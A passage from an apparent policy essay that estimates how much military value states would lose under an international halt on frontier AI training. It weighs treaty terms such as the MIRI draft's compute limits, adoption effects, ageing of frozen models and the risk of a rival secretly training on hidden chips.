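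The result expresses the loss as a share of AI's contribution, so the loss is a much smaller share of total fighting strength. If AI provides a tenth of a force's strength, losing 20 per cent of that contribution reduces the force's total strength by 2 per cent.

Some states would keep more than the public weights. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that AI far beyond human ability could kill everyone, published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would let companies keep running existing services such as ChatGPT. An American military headquarters could then keep its closed models too, and would lose somewhat less than the formula suggests.

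### Two invented cases

Suppose that five years into a halt, translation, triage, summarizing, logistics, paperwork and mission analysis have together lost 5 per cent of their value, and all other military uses of AI, including hacking, steering drones and designing weapons, have lost 40 per cent.

| | Desk tasks carry 90% of the value | Desk tasks carry 50% of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from the desk tasks | 0.9 × 5% = 4.5% | 0.5 × 5% = 2.5% |
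| Loss from everything else | 0.1 × 40% = 4% | 0.5 × 40% = 20% |
| Total | 8.5% | 22.5% |

Moving ten percentage points of weight from the desk tasks to the others adds 3.5 points to the total. Doubling the loss on the desk tasks to 10 per cent adds 4.5 points in the left-hand case and 2.5 in the right-hand one. The total therefore depends at least as much on the weights as on anything a benchmark measures.

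The 5 per cent is also an average, and mission analysis probably loses more than the other desk tasks. If mission analysis makes up a fifth of the desk tasks' value and loses 21 per cent while the others lose 1 per cent, the average loss is 5 per cent. With the same losses, the average rises to 9 per cent if mission analysis makes up two fifths of the value.

No published pilot measures how much each task matters. User counts for CamoGPT and NIPRGPT show where people found a model handy, but the hours spent on a task are a poor guide to its value. A staff might spend 95 hours a week on memos and five on judging whether the enemy will attack. If that judgement saves a brigade once in ten years, it may be worth more than all the memos.

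An exercise could measure the loss over a whole operation directly, without anyone having to guess the weights. Two equally good staffs would handle the same crisis, one with this year's model and the other with a model from two years earlier, and umpires who didn't know which staff had which model would score the outcomes. The exercise would have to be repeated many times, because luck and the commander's skill probably affect the outcome more than the model does.

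### The case that public weights are enough

Open-weight models can already do most of what a headquarters uses language models for each day. Soldiers drafted awards and reports with a Llama model that is now two years old, and open-weight models translate between major languages about as well as closed ones. On this view, few clerks would notice the improvements lost to a halt in frontier training.

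Research on scaling gives the view some support. Luong notes that each generation of models needs more computing power for a smaller gain, and that the gains differ by task. With good prompts and some fine-tuning for the job, small models can match large ones on some tasks.

A unit can also improve a model's performance without changing its weights, by writing better prompts, connecting more documents, adding a solver or having a second model check the first. Scher and colleagues would have their proposed inspectorate watch for such improvements, because a new way of prompting might make an old model much better at something dangerous. The same method could also make the model better at staff work.

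This view is weak because people judge sufficiency by the work they do now. Rough translation is enough for triage because analysts have learned to work with it. If a newer model could follow 200 noisy radio channels at once and report only what mattered, commanders would soon want that, and today's systems would no longer seem good enough.

### The case that a halt gives up real value

Mission analysis provides the best evidence for a larger loss. Newer models scored higher on MA-Bench in most of the families tested, and even the best model missed over a third of the checklist. Agents may gain even more from better models. If errors are independent, a model that gets 99 per cent of steps right has an even chance of finishing a 69-step job, while one that gets 99.9 per cent right has an even chance of finishing a 693-step job. The shorter job might be filing a travel claim and the longer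 one moving a battalion by rail.

A model that can't do the longer job at all has no value for it, so the loss on that task is 100 per cent. Tasks like this are easy to leave out of the calculation because nobody uses AI for them yet. Suppose they would make up a fifth of AI's military value in five years, and the other four fifths lose 8.5 per cent, as in the milder case above. The total loss is then 0.8 × 8.5% + 0.2 × 100% = 26.8%, more than in either case in the table.

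The PLA's plans suggest that states expect gains of this kind. According to McFaul and Bresnick, many Chinese strategists believe that AI will allow faster and better decisions, and that the force that develops and adopts it better will gain an advantage. McFaul and Bresnick also argue that slowing China's commercial laboratories would hold back the PLA. If so, a general halt would slow every army that relies on commercial models.

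However, McFaul and Bresnick write about limits on computing power, which would affect more than training. When PLA units sought American computing power, they most often asked to buy chips directly. An army can use chips to run or fine-tune a model it already has, and could still do so if only frontier training were halted. Their evidence therefore supports the view that the PLA wants more AI, but is only weak evidence that it needs better models.

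Armies could also use people to make up part of the loss. An officer can approve each stage of the rail move, which adds some hours. This works less well against an enemy whose system doesn't wait for approval.

### The case that adoption matters more

Some scholars think the main constraint is how widely a country adopts AI, rather than which models it has. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that a general-purpose technology benefits the country that spreads it most widely, not necessarily the one that leads the newest industries. (Roughly) Daily's *Technology doesn’t force us… it merely opens the door* recounts his example of Japan, which led the world in semiconductors and consumer electronics in the 1980s but didn't overtake the United States in the information revolution that followed.

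Michael Horowitz, also a political scientist, has long made the related argument that a new technology helps armed forces only as far as they can pay for it and reorganise around it. *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, by Plumb and Horowitz, discusses this problem in the Defense Department, where both held senior posts.

American defence writers often see adoption as the limit. FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) attributes the Pentagon's past failures to adoption rather than invention. CSET's *Honchoing AI in the Air Force* identifies the limit as people who can fit the tools into real work. The US Army War College's *Constraint Breeds Lethality* describes steady upgrades to Russia's Lancet attack drone, including longer range and a stronger warhead, and attributes them to the pressure of constraint. These upgrades show that a force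 can greatly improve a weapon without a frontier language model, but they provide little evidence about staff work.

Slow adoption also delays the military effects of a halt. If a force takes two years to put a new model into use, then on the day of the halt it is using models from two years earlier, and it can spend the next two years installing better ones that already exist. It loses nothing until the third year. After five years, it is missing three years of progress instead of five.

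The Pentagon is trying to remove that delay. War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release, but leaves the method to later guidance. The article argues that broad use matters more than having the most advanced system first, though the Pentagon evidently wants both.

A state may be right to put wider adoption ahead of newer models, because the average benefit per staff member is the share of staff who use a model multiplied by its value to each user. If 40 per cent of staff use a model worth 100 to each user, the average benefit is 40. A newer model worth 125 would raise that to 50, while persuading 80 per cent of staff to use the old model would raise it to 80. But at 80 per cent adoption, the newer model would raise the average to 100, so a halt would forgo 20 per staff member instead of 10. In both cases,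 the loss is a fifth of the benefit the newer model would provide. Better adoption gives a state something useful to do during a halt, but it doesn't make the missing models less valuable, and a state that refused to join the halt could improve adoption too.

The one real saving from forgoing frontier training is that a force that isn't expecting a new model every few months can test one thoroughly, train its staff once and connect it properly to its databases. Nobody has measured how much of the Pentagon's effort goes into switching models, so the size of this saving is unknown.

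War would weaken the adoption argument. Carnegie Endowment (2026) blames slow American adoption on entrenched habits, slow bureaucracy and a weakened industrial base, and expects a total war with a country like China to remove most of these barriers. A better model would then reach troops quickly, so lacking one would matter most in the kind of war planners most fear. This forecast relies mainly on evidence from one technology. GovAI's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the US Military* explains that the author used autonomous drones as the case study. Drones need factories and pilots, so planning software might spread faster, even in peacetime.

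### How a frozen model ages

A copy of a model's weights made today will work the same way in 2036 if someone keeps a machine that can run it. Scher and colleagues estimate that AI chips last only a few years, but their draft would allow factories to keep making replacements under supervision.

The model's knowledge becomes outdated, as when Qwen3-8B named the wrong Secretary of Defense. How much this matters depends on the task. Ukrainian grammar will hardly change in five years, so a frozen model will still translate a repair manual well. It will do worse on soldiers' slang and the names of new weapons, unless the unit keeps its glossary up to date. To summarize a patrol report, the model mostly needs the information in the report itself.

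Planning suffers more, because the staff may not notice which piece of the model's knowledge is out of date. Suppose an ally closes an air base to foreign forces two years after the model's training ended. When asked to plan an evacuation, the model treats the base as open and searches the document store for its runway length. The search returns the length but misses the closure notice in the same store. A staff could reduce the danger by including a short list of recent changes in every prompt.

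Enemies also adapt, and a halt would give anyone planting false reports years to study the same public model.

Further training helps with all of these. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, but by Luong's figures it uses only 32 billion of them for each token. Suppose an army wants to update it every year with everything published by 1,000 news sites, each posting 100 articles a day of 800 tokens each. That comes to about 29 billion tokens:

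6 × (32 × 10^9) × (29 × 10^9) ≈ 5.6 × 10^21 FLOP

This is about 24 times the computing used for all of SALUTE's training, and roughly 1/90,000 of what was used for Grok 4. A military could therefore keep what it has with little computing, but only if the agreement allows some training.

### What draft agreements allow

Scher and colleagues count fine-tuning as training. They also treat any further training of a model from before the agreement as "post-training", which has its own, lower limit. The table shows what an army could do under their draft. It gives the size of groups of chips in H100s, the Nvidia chip that was standard for training large models in 2023 and 2024.

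| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Running an existing model on up to 16 H100s or the equivalent | Allowed without declaring the chips |
| Running it on a larger cluster | Allowed in a declared and monitored facility |
| Any training run up to 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Updating an existing model with 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
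| Updating an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Training a new model with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs the same approval |
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned, apart from special exemptions |

MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) keeps the same limits. The earlier *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) also has two levels, a ban above one threshold and regulation above a lower one. Like MIRI's text, the definitions in *Article II*, a related draft from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, count fine-tuning.

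The yearly news update for Kimi K2 would use too little compute to require approval. The MIRI draft sets its limits per training run and doesn't specify whether successive runs on one model count together. If they did, the army would need approval from the second year on, but ten yearly updates would total 5.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is still below the level at which training is banned.

Memory could be a tighter limit than FLOP. Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters, would need 16,000 gigabytes, while 16 H100s have 1,280. The army would have to train it in a declared facility or use a method that changes only a small part of the weights. A 30-billion-parameter model would fit on the undeclared chips, which could train it on the same news update in about four days.

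For training on secret material, the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP matters more than the ban. Anyone planning a larger run must first report all the training code and data, and must hand over the finished model if the inspectorate asks for it. The inspectorate shares what it learns with both Washington and Beijing. Inspectors may not take data away, but no army would want a rival's officials reading its intercepts on site, so armies would keep these runs below the threshold.

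The draft also allows some new base models. With the inspectors' approval, a developer could train a new 8-billion-parameter model on about 21 trillion tokens within the limit of 10^24 FLOP. That is ample for a small model with up-to-date knowledge, but larger models trained within the limit would be well behind today's best. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, so by the end of 2026 a model as good as V3 might need only a ninth as much and fit within the limit. They propose banning research into better training methods, which would stop most further gains of this kind.

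None of the draft's 15 articles bans publishing the weights of a permitted model. Scher and colleagues also accept that nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public. An army without its own developers could therefore keep its old models and might still get new small ones. Negotiators could add a ban on publication, because a state worried about misuse would have good reason to ask for one.

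Other proposals differ on adaptation. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a cap on training compute. He expects that models at least as powerful as today's will remain free to use, and that models will keep improving under the cap through better data and methods. If so, the loss in the formula would be smaller, because the public weights would improve.

Plan A, a July 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, a research non-profit, might be stricter at first. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group wants to delay superintelligence to 2040. Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, understands the plan as constraining dangerous new training while allowing existing systems to stay in use. But hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, describes a temporary pause on all new training runs, probably enforced by checking that chips only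 run models and don't train them. One way is to connect the chips with slow cables. If the pause covered fine-tuning, an army could update its documents, prompts and glossaries, but not its model's weights. This would do little harm to desk work over a year, but after ten years planners would be using a model whose training was at least a decade old.

The formula omits a military disadvantage of the MIRI draft. Each state must register the location of every cluster above 16 H100s, and the United States and China would see the register, so a headquarters with such a cluster would reveal the location of its computers to a possible enemy. Moving AI chips requires 14 days' notice, except in emergencies. A mobile headquarters would probably prefer to stay at or below 16 chips, which could just hold a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter but would leave little memory for long documents.

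### When a rival might cheat

A general who is convinced that public weights are good enough for every desk task might still oppose the agreement, because she fears the other side will secretly train something better. If it did, her translation system would work as well as before, but her networks would face attacks from a model that finds flaws her own model can't.

If both sides stop frontier training, neither the attacker nor the defender has next year's model, so the 40 per cent loss in the invented cases overstates the harm. That figure may be too low if only one side stops.

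Even if public weights were sufficient for a state's military needs, an agreement to forgo frontier training would still expose it to cheating by a rival. Suppose the state would lose 8.5 points if everyone complied and another 60 if a rival cheated undetected, which it considers 10% likely. Its expected loss is 8.5 + 0.1 × 60 = 14.5 points. Perfectly sufficient public weights would eliminate the 8.5 points but not the other 6, which only better detection or a smaller advantage from cheating can reduce. Refusing to sign is also risky, because the rival would then train openly and might win.

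The chance that cheating succeeds depends on its scale. The table uses Scher and colleagues' estimates of training speed and of what intelligence services could find. The third column applies that training speed to a run the size of Grok 4's.

| Hidden chips (H100s or equivalent) | Time to reach the 10^24 limit | Time for a run the size of Grok 4's | Chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 117 days | About 160 years | Low |
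| 1,000 | 12 days | About 16 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 1.6 years | Probably high |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 2 months | Very high |

A small hidden site could easily break the training limit, but it would need 16 years to build a 2025 frontier model from scratch. That is fairly reassuring, though the site could instead train an existing model further. With 1,000 chips, it could do ten times the permitted amount of training in 12 days, and nobody knows how much military advantage that would bring. Secret research would also shorten the 16-year run. If it kept cutting the computing needed by two-thirds each year, then after three years the run would take about seven months.

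Inspections would catch some of this, but the draft requires every member of the governing council to consent to a surprise inspection. The only members at first would be the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of itself. Both countries would still have satellites, spies and informers. A refusal would look suspicious, but it wouldn't prove a violation, since a state might refuse in order to protect a secret military site.

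Proposals differ in how much trust they require. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says Plan A's chip tracking should make the deal "trustless", meaning that neither side could cheat even if it wanted to. Finke plans for a worse case, in which states can't shut down each other's training and comply mainly to protect their reputations. A general who expects Finke's case has much more reason to worry than one who expects the tracking to work.

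Letting armies keep running today's models also makes it easier for a country to break the agreement suddenly, because the same chips can train new models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if states destroyed their chips and chip factories, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. That would make cheating much less attractive, but armies would also lose the machines that translate, summarize and draft. Scher and colleagues chose instead to have states keep the chips under monitoring.

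A halt would also freeze countries' AI rankings. CNAS (2026) calls any lead in model performance "likely ephemeral", and Modern War Institute notes that open-weight models follow within about three months. Both assume that followers keep training. Under a halt, the best closed model would stay ahead of open-weight models for as long as the agreement lasted. Finke assumes that the United States leads China by about seven months. China might object to a deal that made this gap permanent, or be more tempted to cheat. American negotiators have the opposite worry. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the US technological lead among the drawbacks of their own plan, since the United States could no longer extend it.

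States have accepted such limits before. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union each gave up a possible advantage in missile defence. The treaty lasted 30 years, until President George W. Bush withdrew the United States, citing the threat of missiles from terrorists and rogue states, which were not parties to it. The Biological Weapons Convention is a worse precedent, because Boris Yeltsin admitted that Moscow had violated it.

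A state that fears either outcome will look closely at the terms for leaving. Finke recommends four months' notice, because a company has built a large AI data centre in that time and a country outside the agreement might do the same. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, and the departing state must also give up or disable every cluster above 16 H100s. Its army would lose the machines that run its largest models just when the state had stopped trusting its rivals.
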